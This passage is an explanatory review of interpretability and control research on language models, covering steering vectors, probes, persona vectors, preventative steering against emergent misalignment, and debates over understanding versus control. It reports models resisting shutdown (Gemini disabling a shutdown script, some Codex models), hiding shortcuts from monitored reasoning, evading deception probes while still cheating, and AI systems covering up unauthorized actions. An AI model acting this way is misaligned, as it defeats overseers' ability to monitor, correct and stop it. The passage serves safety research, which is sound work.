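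Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible. Flagged requests now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, while developers using the programming interface get a reason for the refusal. In a statement quoted in Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company said it had hidden the safeguard at first because a visible one takes time to make robust, since people can test it repeatedly to find its limits. It said a hidden safeguard can be narrower, which allowed a quick release with few false alarms. Anthropic now calls this "the wrong tradeoff". Willison welcomed the change but would prefer that the company drop this category of refusals altogether.

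The reversal settled the question of secrecy but left open whether steering is suitable for a product. Anthropic had already let the public use a steered model, Golden Gate Claude, in 2024, but people knew what it had changed. A company could also offer steering openly, as a setting that customers control.

### Steering a model that fills several chips

The largest models do not fit on one chip. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 gigabytes for its weights alone. Engineers therefore split each weight matrix across several chips, which compute parts of the result and exchange them. A steering program has to add its vector at a point where these parts match up.

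During generation, the model also caches what attention needs from earlier tokens, so that it has to process only the newest one. Because it discards most other activations, anyone who wants them has to save them as they appear or run the model again. Steering changes the values cached in later layers, so a company that normally reuses the cache for a common opening prompt cannot share it between steered and unsteered conversations.

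Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, built a system for these conditions, which they published in April. It adds the steering vector inside the normal split computation, so steering needs no extra run of the model. For reading, it saves only the newest token's activations at each layer and applies the logit lens after the text is complete. For 1,500 tokens in a model with 80 layers and 8,192 activations per layer, this takes

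1,500 × 80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes ≈ 2 gigabytes

for each kind of activation it records. The researchers ran Llama 3.1 70B this way on four graphics cards with 48 gigabytes each. Across the models and multiple-choice tests they used, stronger steering shifted the answers further in the intended direction.

They describe the speed as that of normal generation and report about 21 tokens a second for the 70-billion-parameter model. Their main figure, a 41-fold speedup, is relative to an older tool that runs the model again for every layer, so it does not show how much the system slows down ordinary generation. The caption of the table with the speeds still contains a note to replace dummy values with measured results, so the exact numbers need checking. The claim of normal speed is still plausible, since adding one vector is a tiny part of the work in each layer.

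### Who can intervene

The main obstacle to steering a large model is therefore access, not computing power. Alfano and colleagues' probe needs Beam's activations, and because they trained it for that model, it would not work on another without new training. When a model's weights are private, only the developer and the partners it admits can read or change its internals. Customers have to accept the developer's account of what it monitors and alters, as the first two days of Fable 5 showed.

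Anyone with the hardware can read and change the internals of an open-weight model. A hospital could run its own probe for dangerous advice, and a company could steer a model's tone and publish the vector. Goodfire has trained probes for cyber misuse on another company's model, Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI in China. But whoever runs the model decides whether to run a probe, so the developer cannot count on probes to prevent misuse once other people have the weights.

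## Is it better to intervene while a model runs or while it is trained?

Steering vectors and probes work only while someone runs them. A developer can instead try to change what the model learns, so it needs less correction later. Researchers have tested this mainly on emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from narrow training to unrelated subjects.

### The features behind emergent misalignment

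Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced the same effect by training on bad advice about health, law and other subjects (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). After training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

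To find out what had changed inside the model, they compared it before and after fine-tuning:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer.
2. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 questions that might bring out bad behaviour, and ranked the features by how much their average activity had increased.
3. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features. They kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent.
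4. They read the texts that activate these ten features most.

Wang and colleagues called the strongest feature "toxic persona". It was active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and on prompts that try to get around a model's safety training by giving it a role to play. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o answer like a comic villain, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models less malicious. Several of the other nine features were related to sarcasm. The researchers selected features by their effect on the output, so they did not have to rely on labels.

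Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned many characters from its original training text, including villains. Making a villain more active makes bad car advice more likely, so fine-tuning on such advice strengthens the villain, which also affects the model's answers on unrelated subjects such as robbing banks. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering with a single feature made as many as 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. They searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

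The toxic persona feature also gave an early warning. Its activity rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Bad behaviour appeared in the test once 25% of the health advice data, or 75% of the code data, was bad.

Wang and colleagues repaired the model trained on insecure code by fine-tuning it further, without any steering. Fine-tuning on secure code for 35 steps, with four examples per step, cut misaligned answers to 0.1%, and fine-tuning on correct health advice cut them to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours were still slightly above their original level after 180 steps.

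Fine-tuning a model on good data may repair it less completely than it seems. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Dubiński and colleagues, who found that a model fine-tuned this way can pass the usual tests and still misbehave when a prompt contains certain cues.

### From a description to a vector

Wang and colleagues needed a misaligned model before they could find the features. Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, need only a description of a trait, such as "evil" or "sycophantic". Riché and colleagues reimplemented the procedure, starting from a prompt that asks for the trait:

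1. A language model writes five pairs of instructions, one asking for the trait and one for its opposite, along with 50 questions likely to bring it out.
2. The model under study answers every question ten times under each instruction.
3. A judge scores the answers from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. A pair of answers stays in the set only if both are coherent, the first scores at least 50 for the trait and the second scores less.
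4. A program averages the activations over the tokens of each answer and takes the difference of means.

The model therefore has to show the trait when asked. When their models refused or failed to show a trait, Riché and colleagues had to use the pairs with the largest difference in score.

Developers can use a persona vector in three ways. To monitor the trait it represents, they compute the dot product of each activation with the vector, and treat a rise during a conversation or after fine-tuning as a warning. To suppress the trait in a finished model, they subtract the vector while the model generates text. Less intuitively, they can *add* the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards, which is called preventative steering.

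### Why adding "evil" can prevent it

Suppose one number measures how evil an answer is. The training answers have a level of 3, the weights contribute *w*, which starts at 0, and steering contributes α. Training adjusts *w* to minimise

(*w* + α − 3)²

Without steering, *w* rises to 3 and the model becomes evil. If α is 3, the error is already zero and *w* doesn't change, so removing the vector leaves a model with no added evil. If α is 5, training lowers *w* to −2 to compensate.

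Riché and colleagues describe the method as the second case, where the weights don't need to learn the trait because the vector supplies it. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, describe it as the third, where the weights move away from the trait. In both cases, the weights must still learn whatever else the answers teach, such as French, because the vector doesn't supply it.

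Kaczér and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 7B on four datasets of harmful answers, about code, law, medicine and security. They compared preventative steering with other methods, including inoculation prompting, where an instruction to be evil is present only during training. The table shows averages over the four datasets.

| Fine-tuning method | Misaligned on general questions | Misaligned on the trained subject | Incoherent on general questions |
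|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| With the "evil" vector added | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| With an instruction to be evil | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% |
| With a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| With 5% selected safe answers mixed in | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

The vector reduced emergent misalignment by an average of 96.6% across the datasets. The third column measures whether the model still learned what it was trained to do. Higher is better in this test, because a company that sells fine-tuning doesn't want its safeguard to block what customers are trying to teach. The vector blocked some of this learning, though hardly any for code.

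Mixing safe answers into the training data worked nearly as well against emergent misalignment, and the model still learned the narrow task, but its text was less coherent. Kaczér and colleagues chose answers to which an aligned model assigned much higher probability than misaligned models did, which requires the models' predictions but not their activations. Each result in the table comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

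### The effect on other abilities

Preventative steering usually did no damage on harmless tasks. Steered models learned arithmetic with swapped operators about as well as models under ordinary fine-tuning. On questions in Faroese, the steered model gave exactly the right answer 48.8% of the time, compared with 41.6% for ordinary fine-tuning.

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, adding the "evil" vector hurt the model's performance. A smaller Qwen model answered 66.3% of school mathematics problems correctly before training and 90.7% after ordinary reinforcement learning, but only 66.0% after training with the vector at strength 1 and 38.3% at strength 5. One possible reason is that fine-tuning uses fixed answers, while in reinforcement learning the model learns from its own answers, which the vector has already disturbed. A written instruction to be evil did no such harm (91.0%), so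 the damage probably came from changing the activations, not from the evil role.

None of this shows that preventative steering is better than suppressing the trait at run time. Kaczér and colleagues report a reduction of about 95% with their best methods, while the reduction was about 85% when Wang and colleagues steered SAE features in a finished model. But the two groups used different models, training data and judges, and these figures don't measure general ability. With preventative steering, the finished model runs without a vector, which avoids the loss of relevance and fluency that run-time steering often causes. However, the developer must choose the trait and strength before training and can correct a bad choice only by training again, whereas the developer can adjust or remove a run-time vector in a moment.

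Developers can also build a steering edit into the weights of a finished model. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) tested how well such edits survive later fine-tuning in five models. The edit itself stayed almost intact, but fine-tuning could undo much of its effect on behaviour, depending on how strongly the new training opposed that effect. This matters most for open models, since their users often fine-tune them.

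### Deleting a concept during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, does the reverse of preventative steering. It deletes the unwanted concept from the activations during training. As Riché and colleagues describe it, the researchers first fine-tune a model and compare its activations with the original's. They use principal components or SAE features to split the difference into directions, and a person or a language model picks out the directions that represent the concept. Then they train again from the original model with the edit

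*h*′ = *h* − *QQ*ᵀ*h*

where the columns of *Q* are the chosen directions, at right angles to each other and each of length 1. This is the deletion used in *Amnesic Probing*, applied to several directions at once. Any change that training makes along these directions at that layer disappears before it can affect the answer. It can't reduce the error, so training has no reason to make it and has to fit the data in some other way. The finished model runs without the edit.

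Riché and colleagues compared concept ablation with preventative steering in nine experiments. Each training set combined a trait the model should learn with one it should not, such as answering in French and recommending dangerous extreme sports. On average, concept ablation gave a worse trade-off between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one. Their version of concept ablation took its directions from a separate set of weights trained to show the unwanted trait, so the result may not hold for the original method.

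Their own method did best on average. They trained a small set of added weights to show the unwanted trait, attached them during the main training and removed them afterwards. The idea is the same as in preventative steering, but with trained weights instead of a vector. The margins of error were wide, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

They also looked for hidden triggers. After training with an instruction to be malicious, a model could behave well under ordinary prompts but badly when told "You are not a malicious, evil assistant." The negated instruction was apparently similar enough to the original to bring the trait back. Models trained with the basic version of the added weights showed no new triggers of this kind.

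### Using a probe as a reward

These methods change activations during training but not the training objective. Researchers have also used internal features to decide what a model is rewarded for. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* (2026) applies this to hallucination. One set of probes uses the activations to flag claims that the model has probably made up. The model can then correct or withdraw each flagged claim, and other probes grade the result. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring corrections more likely.

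According to *The Most Forbidden Technique is not always forbidden*, a review posted on LessWrong in July 2026, the trained model was 58% less likely to hallucinate than the original. That figure is for the model running with the probes, so it combines the effect of training with the effect of flagging claims at run time.

A probe's score can serve as a training reward for qualities that are hard to judge from the text. For example, a person grading an answer may not know whether the model is guessing, but the activations may contain some sign of it. However, there may be easier ways for the model to change the score than by being honest.

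### The danger of training against a detector

If developers penalise a model whenever a lie detector responds, the model may stop lying, or it may learn to lie in ways the detector misses. The detector doesn't respond in either case, so the developers may lose a tool for checking the model and gain false confidence in it. Some safety researchers call this kind of training "the most forbidden technique".

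Google described a similar failure in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026). During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to figures from Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the run, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

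In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model's silence about shortcuts, though the run Google analysed was small and not part of any production model.

The experiment concerns text, so it is only an analogy for activations. A model can leave a word out of its written reasoning and still carry out the same plan. It is less clear how easily training could keep a probe from detecting a plan in the activations that produce it.

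### Does it happen with activations?

The answer depends partly on how the probe enters the training. If developers add the probe's score to the training error and compute gradients through it, training can directly adjust the activations until the score falls, whatever the model writes. Most reinforcement learning for language models works differently. In simplified form, each update is

change in weights ∝ *A* × ∇ log *P*(answer)

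where *A* is how much better the answer's reward was than average, and the gradient shows how to make that answer more likely. The probe affects only *A*. An answer that triggers it becomes less likely, but no part of the update tells the model to write the same answer with different activations.

A commenter on *No, detached linear probes won't save us* objected that a model's internal representations are as much a part of it as its behaviour. Another replied that rotating all the directions in the residual stream and adjusting the weights to match would leave every answer unchanged. A probe trained before the rotation would fail, but the training update does not push the model towards such a rotation. Activations can still shift as a side effect of learning to write different answers.

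Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026), in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, tested this with programming tasks in which the model could see the test that would score it and could cheat by writing the expected result directly into the program. They reduced the reward when a deception probe responded. According to the LessWrong review, some models became honest, while others kept cheating but changed how they wrote about it. They presented the cheat as good engineering, filled the answer with noise, or cheated in the graded code and then openly admitted it. The probe failed to flag these answers even when it read the original model's activations, so the changes in the text were enough to evade it.

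When the penalties for deception and for departing from the original model's predictions were large enough, all four models studied tended to become honest. They also passed all the tests as often as models trained with no incentive to cheat. But a penalty that is too weak may produce a model that hides its cheating better.

The probes also became less reliable when training included no penalty. After ordinary reinforcement learning on these tasks, the AUROC of probes trained on other kinds of deception fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. The models had become more likely to call this kind of cheating acceptable, so they may no longer have represented it as deception. A new probe trained on the task still detected the cheating perfectly. Adding the penalty did not make the shift larger. Avoiding probes during training is therefore not enough to keep existing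 probes accurate.

In a more worrying experiment from the review, Gupta and Jenner rewarded models for producing harmful text that a probe did not detect. About 30% of the evasion remained when they ran the original and trained models on identical text, so the activations themselves had changed. But the models could earn this reward only by producing harmful text, whereas in the programming tasks a model could also succeed by writing an honest program. Whether a penalty leads to honesty or evasion may depend on how hard the honest solution is to find, and neither experiment tests a task where an honest solution exists but is very hard to find.

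The LessWrong review therefore recommends keeping some detectors out of training, and choosing ones that are unlikely to fail in the same cases as those used as rewards. Developers can hold back probes from other layers or train new ones afterwards. This is harder with written reasoning, because nobody can find a plan by reading the text once it no longer appears there. Goodfire also computed its rewards by applying probes to a frozen copy of the original model as it read the new model's answers. Changes in the new model's activations can't fool these probes, though a misleading answer still can. After training, Goodfire found that its probes still worked as monitors on the new model. But the task was favourable, because a model can usually avoid making things up by admitting that it doesn't know.

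## Does controlling a model require understanding it?

Developers can add an "evil" vector during training, or use a probe's score as a reward, without knowing how the model computes its answers. Both methods have changed models' behaviour in tests. Researchers disagree about whether these results are enough, because a method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning.

### Levers and explanations

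Being able to change something is different from being able to explain it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it relieves pain, and astronomers can explain eclipses without being able to change them.

A developer can steer a language model with the difference between its activations on two prompts, without knowing how it produces its words. Understanding part of a model may also not help a developer control it. Causal tracing may correctly show where a model's activations carry a fact, but Hase and colleagues found that this did not predict where an edit would work.

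We can control a network without knowing what it computes, but we may then be unable to predict its output on new inputs. Suppose a network computes a hidden number *h* from its input *x* and returns *h*. In tests, it returns 0 for 0 and 1 for 1, which fits both *h* = *x* and *h* = *x*². Subtracting 1 from *h* lowers the output by 1 under either rule. But if a user enters 5, the steered output is 4 under the first rule and 24 under the second.

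One more test would settle this case, but nobody can test every text that users might send to a language model. Confidence about untested inputs therefore has to come partly from something other than testing. People disagree about how much explanation that confidence requires and whether anyone can obtain that explanation.

### Understanding the whole network

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao argues that researchers should still try to understand neural networks completely. Gao works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving a personal opinion.

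Part of Gao's argument is that mechanistic understanding would help diagnose problems in models, as a debugger does in ordinary programs. A programmer can look for a fault by printing a few values at a time, but a debugger gives a much fuller view and often exposes several wrong assumptions at once. Mechanistic understanding would help most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, for example when a model may be behaving well only to avoid being caught.

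Gao also wants knowledge that will still apply to future models, which may look very different from today's. Someone who fixes software by changing settings until the fault disappears doesn't know when it will come back.

Gao has no precise definition of full understanding but proposes demanding tests. In one, researchers write an explanation of when each feature is active, predict the activations from the explanations alone, and replace the real activations in the model with the predictions. If the explanations are right, the model should perform as well as before. Every existing method scores zero on the strongest tests researchers can devise, so they use weaker ones.

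There has been progress on those weaker tests. In 2022, researchers explained how GPT-2 small picks the right name in sentences like the one about Mary, John and the milk. Their circuit has more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and doesn't cover the feed-forward blocks. Gao's team now explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the team trained new models to be easier to interpret, so the comparison with GPT-2 is only rough. Gao hopes this approach could eventually give a full account of a model like GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018.

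A commenter on Gao's post replied that no person could hold a full account of a large model in their head, because the model has learned so much detail about the world. Looking up only the part relevant to a given question doesn't help, since one would also have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model changes the answer. Even an account that correctly predicted 99% of a model's answers could miss every instance of a behaviour that appears in one conversation in 10,000. Orgad and colleagues likewise say that verifying the absence of dangerous mechanisms is largely unsolved, even for models whose weights are public.

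The objection is strong against relying on understanding as a guarantee, but much weaker against using it for debugging, because a partial account can still show which of two explanations is right. Another commenter adds that correcting a model using a signal from its activations encourages changes that hide the signal, as in the experiments on training against probes. A developer who understood the mechanism might be able to fix the cause instead. That possibility is a reason to fund the research, but nobody can rely on the result yet, and Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible.

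### Starting from a safety problem

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, now thinks the most ambitious version of the programme is probably dead, according to Wiblin, who interviewed him.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) instead start with a goal that matters for the safety of future AI, which they call a North Star. They then choose a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that should track progress towards the goal. They try the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading a model's written reasoning, and develop new ones only when those fail.

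The main example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) is Anthropic's attempt to suppress evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nanda and colleagues credit the success to subtracting the difference between activations on two prompts, and dismiss the search for near-complete understanding as useless for this purpose. That is a little harsh, because most of the vectors Anthropic tried were SAE features, and SAEs came out of that search, though they report that SAEs did not beat the simpler vectors.

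They describe this experiment as control rather than understanding. They sort research by whether it uses a model's internals and whether it aims to understand the model.

| | To understand the model | For another purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Uses activations or weights | Tracing a circuit | Steering against evaluation awareness, probes for misuse |
| Uses only text | Reading a model's reasoning to explain its behaviour | Ordinary training and testing |

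The team used to concentrate on the top left cell. It now works in every cell except the bottom right.

One of its investigations belongs in the bottom left. Gemini 2.5 Pro was told that its computer would shut down before it finished a series of mathematics problems, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. Gemini's written reasoning suggested confusion rather than self-protection, because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the researchers added that the shutdown took absolute precedence, Gemini always complied. A correct explanation had led to an effective intervention, and neither required access to activations. The explanation may not extend to other models, since Palisade, another research group, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

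The pragmatic approach depends on good proxies, but a proxy can stop tracking the goal once people optimise for the proxy (Goodhart's law). Nanda and colleagues imagine a lie detector that responds only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It would do very well on a test full of such admissions but miss strategic deception.

They also describe real cases. In the first half of 2024, the team judged SAEs mainly by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of features, and learned little about whether SAEs were useful. In another project, researchers had to discover a goal that colleagues had secretly trained into a model. The data they received included some obviously suspicious training documents, so they could make much of their progress with a good search tool. If a model had a real hidden goal, its training data might contain no such documents.

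Nanda and colleagues recommend regularly asking how a proxy could diverge from the goal and testing on different data. These checks catch only the differences that someone thinks of. Checking a proxy is hardest when the goal concerns future models, because nobody can yet compare the proxy with them.

A post called *the pragmatic interpretability trap* goes further and argues that researchers who measure success by intervention will always neglect understanding. It says natural language autoencoders fail at both, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the description may be invented. Both complaints have some force, but it's wrong to say the method fails at both, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the descriptions to find the faulty training data behind Claude Opus 4.6's answers in Russian.

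### Judging research by the decisions it changes

Orgad and colleagues would judge interpretability research by whether it leads people to take actions they otherwise wouldn't, for a purpose outside interpretability. That purpose may be safety, a more accurate model or a better medical decision, while Nanda's team has a narrower aim.

Orgad and colleagues rate research along two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how exactly the research specifies an action. A remark that a finding "could inform safety research" is near the bottom, and a procedure with implementation details is at the top. Validation is how well researchers have tested whether the action helps. The 2021 paper in which Mor Geva and colleagues proposed that feed-forward blocks work like lookup tables was low on both. Orgad and colleagues place ROME, a fact-editing method that built on this idea, high on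 both.

Many interpretability papers are not actionable enough, even when their authors want them to be. For 21.8% of the submissions to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, at least one reviewer judged the work insufficiently actionable.

ROME changed facts as intended even though tracing was a poor guide to where edits would work. An action can therefore pass its tests while the explanation behind it remains doubtful, which complicates the argument by Orgad and colleagues that a working application is evidence that an insight reflects how the model really behaves. The two dimensions are not enough by themselves, though Orgad and colleagues have a separate criterion for faithfulness that could identify such cases.

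David Bau, whom Orgad and colleagues cite, defends curiosity on the grounds that nobody can yet predict which techniques will be useful. The discovery of induction heads supports this view. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. Researchers discovered them while trying to understand transformers, and Orgad and colleagues say the discovery directly influenced the design of Mamba, a language model with a different architecture. Christopher Potts's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives an older example from 2013, when Zeiler and Fergus used a new attribution method to find a state-of-the-art image classifier.

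Orgad and colleagues don't want to exclude such research. They think it would have more impact if researchers kept track of what their findings make possible. Nanda and colleagues also allow curiosity-driven research, but suggest checking after about two weeks whether it has produced anything a test can confirm.

In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, Hullman objects that both groups are too vague about what a concrete task is. A complete description of a task must include the possible states of the world and how likely they are, the available actions, the information people receive, and the rule for scoring their decisions.

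Suppose auditors have to identify models trained on toxic data, and 20% of the models were. An auditor who never flags a model is right 80% of the time. If a perfect reasoner with all the available information would be right 85% of the time, no explanation method can improve on the 80% by more than 5 points, and a result of 83% is 60% of the possible gain. A better explanation method can help people get closer to the 85% limit but can't raise it, because programs compute explanations from the model and its inputs, which the perfect reasoner already has.

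The scoring rule matters just as much. If missing a toxic model is ten times as bad as a false alarm, an auditor should flag every model whose probability of being toxic is above 1/11, or about 9%. When 20% of the models are toxic and the auditor knows nothing else about them, the auditor should flag them all. A researcher who scored this policy by accuracy would give it only 20%. Hullman says user studies often make this mistake by giving participants one scoring rule, or none, and evaluating them by another. A disappointing result may therefore reflect the task rather than the explanation method.

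### Building the explanation into the model

Rudin proposed using models that people can read instead of explaining black boxes. This approach worked best for tables of data, and Guide Labs, a company that trains interpretable models, has tried to extend it to text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's model Steerling-8B, which Basu and colleagues had used in their triage test. Its developers include Julius Adebayo, who led the sanity checks on saliency maps, and Andreas Madsen, who had co-written *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, which criticised earlier designs that claimed to be interpretable.

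The developers first built a list of concepts with a program called Atlas. It extracted hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and labelled over a trillion tokens of text. Steerling-8B learned to represent these concepts while it learned to generate text. It is a diffusion language model, so it learns to fill in hidden tokens and can produce several at once.

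A concept module sits between the transformer and the output matrix. In simplified form, the score of a token *y* is

score(*y*) = Σ *c*ₖ (*e*ₖ · *w*ᵧ) + *r* · *w*ᵧ

Here *c*ₖ is the strength of concept *k*, *e*ₖ is its direction, *w*ᵧ is the output matrix's entry for the token, and *r* is whatever the named concepts don't cover. If "insulin" has a score of 6, for example, 4 points might come from "diabetes", 1 from "medication" and 1 from the remainder. Setting "diabetes" to zero would lower the score to exactly 2. An SAE can't break a score down exactly into named concepts like this, because it only approximates the activations of a model trained without it.

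Madsen and colleagues report that such constraints weaken a model only slightly, contrary to a common assumption. They trained models with and without the concept module across a thousandfold range of computing power, and the drop in performance stayed fixed as the models scaled up. Larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately and relied less on the remainder. At 8 billion parameters, the module makes up 4% of the model. On benchmarks, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation.

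This is good evidence that a model can have readable structure without a large sacrifice, at least at this size. Applying that conclusion to the largest commercial models would be an extrapolation. A more basic limitation is that the exact sum covers only the last step. A large transformer computes the strength of "diabetes", and the formula doesn't explain how. In the triage test, changing the relevant concepts did no better than changing random ones, although that experiment also had problems.

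Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, also considers a single readable layer insufficient, since it captures only one stage of a computation with many steps. Yang wants several checkpoints within each pass through the model, each with a meaning people understand. Later steps must depend on each checkpoint's value, so that changing the value changes what follows. Yang doesn't ask for every part of the network to be readable, because that would rule out superposition and the network could represent far fewer concepts.

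Yang's main argument is that post-hoc methods can't check a computation before it produces an output. When a model acts for a user, that output may be a payment or a medical order, and an explanation that arrives afterwards is too late.

That claim is too strong, because a probe can already score each token before the user sees it, as Alfano and colleagues' probe did. Yang is more justified in saying that lightweight tools of this kind need labelled examples of each behaviour and don't together amount to a general audit.

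In Yang's example, a customer-service model has a checkpoint for the size of a refund, where the company can step in. But an ordinary program could hold every refund above $100 for a person to approve, and no one would need to understand the model's computation. A readable checkpoint becomes useful when the company needs to know which step went wrong, or when the harm is harder to define than a sum of money.

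Nobody has built the general-purpose model that Yang describes, and Yang acknowledges two problems with doing so. The model would need a vocabulary of symbols covering as many subjects as a language model does, and the Cyc project, begun in the 1980s, shows how hard that is to create by hand. Developers would also have to decide which knowledge to put into exact rules and which to leave to the neural network.

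### Why Anthropic changed its priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years pursuing something close to Gao's goal. In the update of 3 December 2026, Lindsey explains that a complete account of a model's mechanisms is no longer the team's main focus, because such an account has proved difficult to obtain and safety work needs help from interpretability now.

This is urgent partly because models may be putting less of their reasoning into words. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Developers who read only the text could therefore miss more of the reasoning.

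Lindsey also points to incidents in which Claude and other AI systems have used cyber exploits against real people and systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted and what in its situation influenced the decision.

These are requests for explanations, so the move toward control has not removed the need for understanding. A steering vector might stop a model from deleting files, but it wouldn't show whether the model had tried to hide something or had misread its instructions. Investigators can answer that question without a full account of the network. When Claude Opus 4.6 ignored a rigged calculator, a circuit trace and a few sentences decoded from its activations were enough to show that deliberate deception was unlikely.

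The team has found translating activations into text more practical than listing every mechanism. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production, though Lindsey judges that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

An imperfect monitor can still be useful as a second line of defence. Suppose it misses 20% of harmful actions and a reader of the model's written reasoning also misses 20%. If their mistakes are unrelated, 4% of harmful actions get past both. If the written reasoning becomes less informative and the reader misses 60%, the figure rises to 12%. It rises further if both tend to miss the same actions. Developers can measure that overlap on known kinds of misbehaviour, but to estimate it for new kinds, they need some idea of why each monitor fails.
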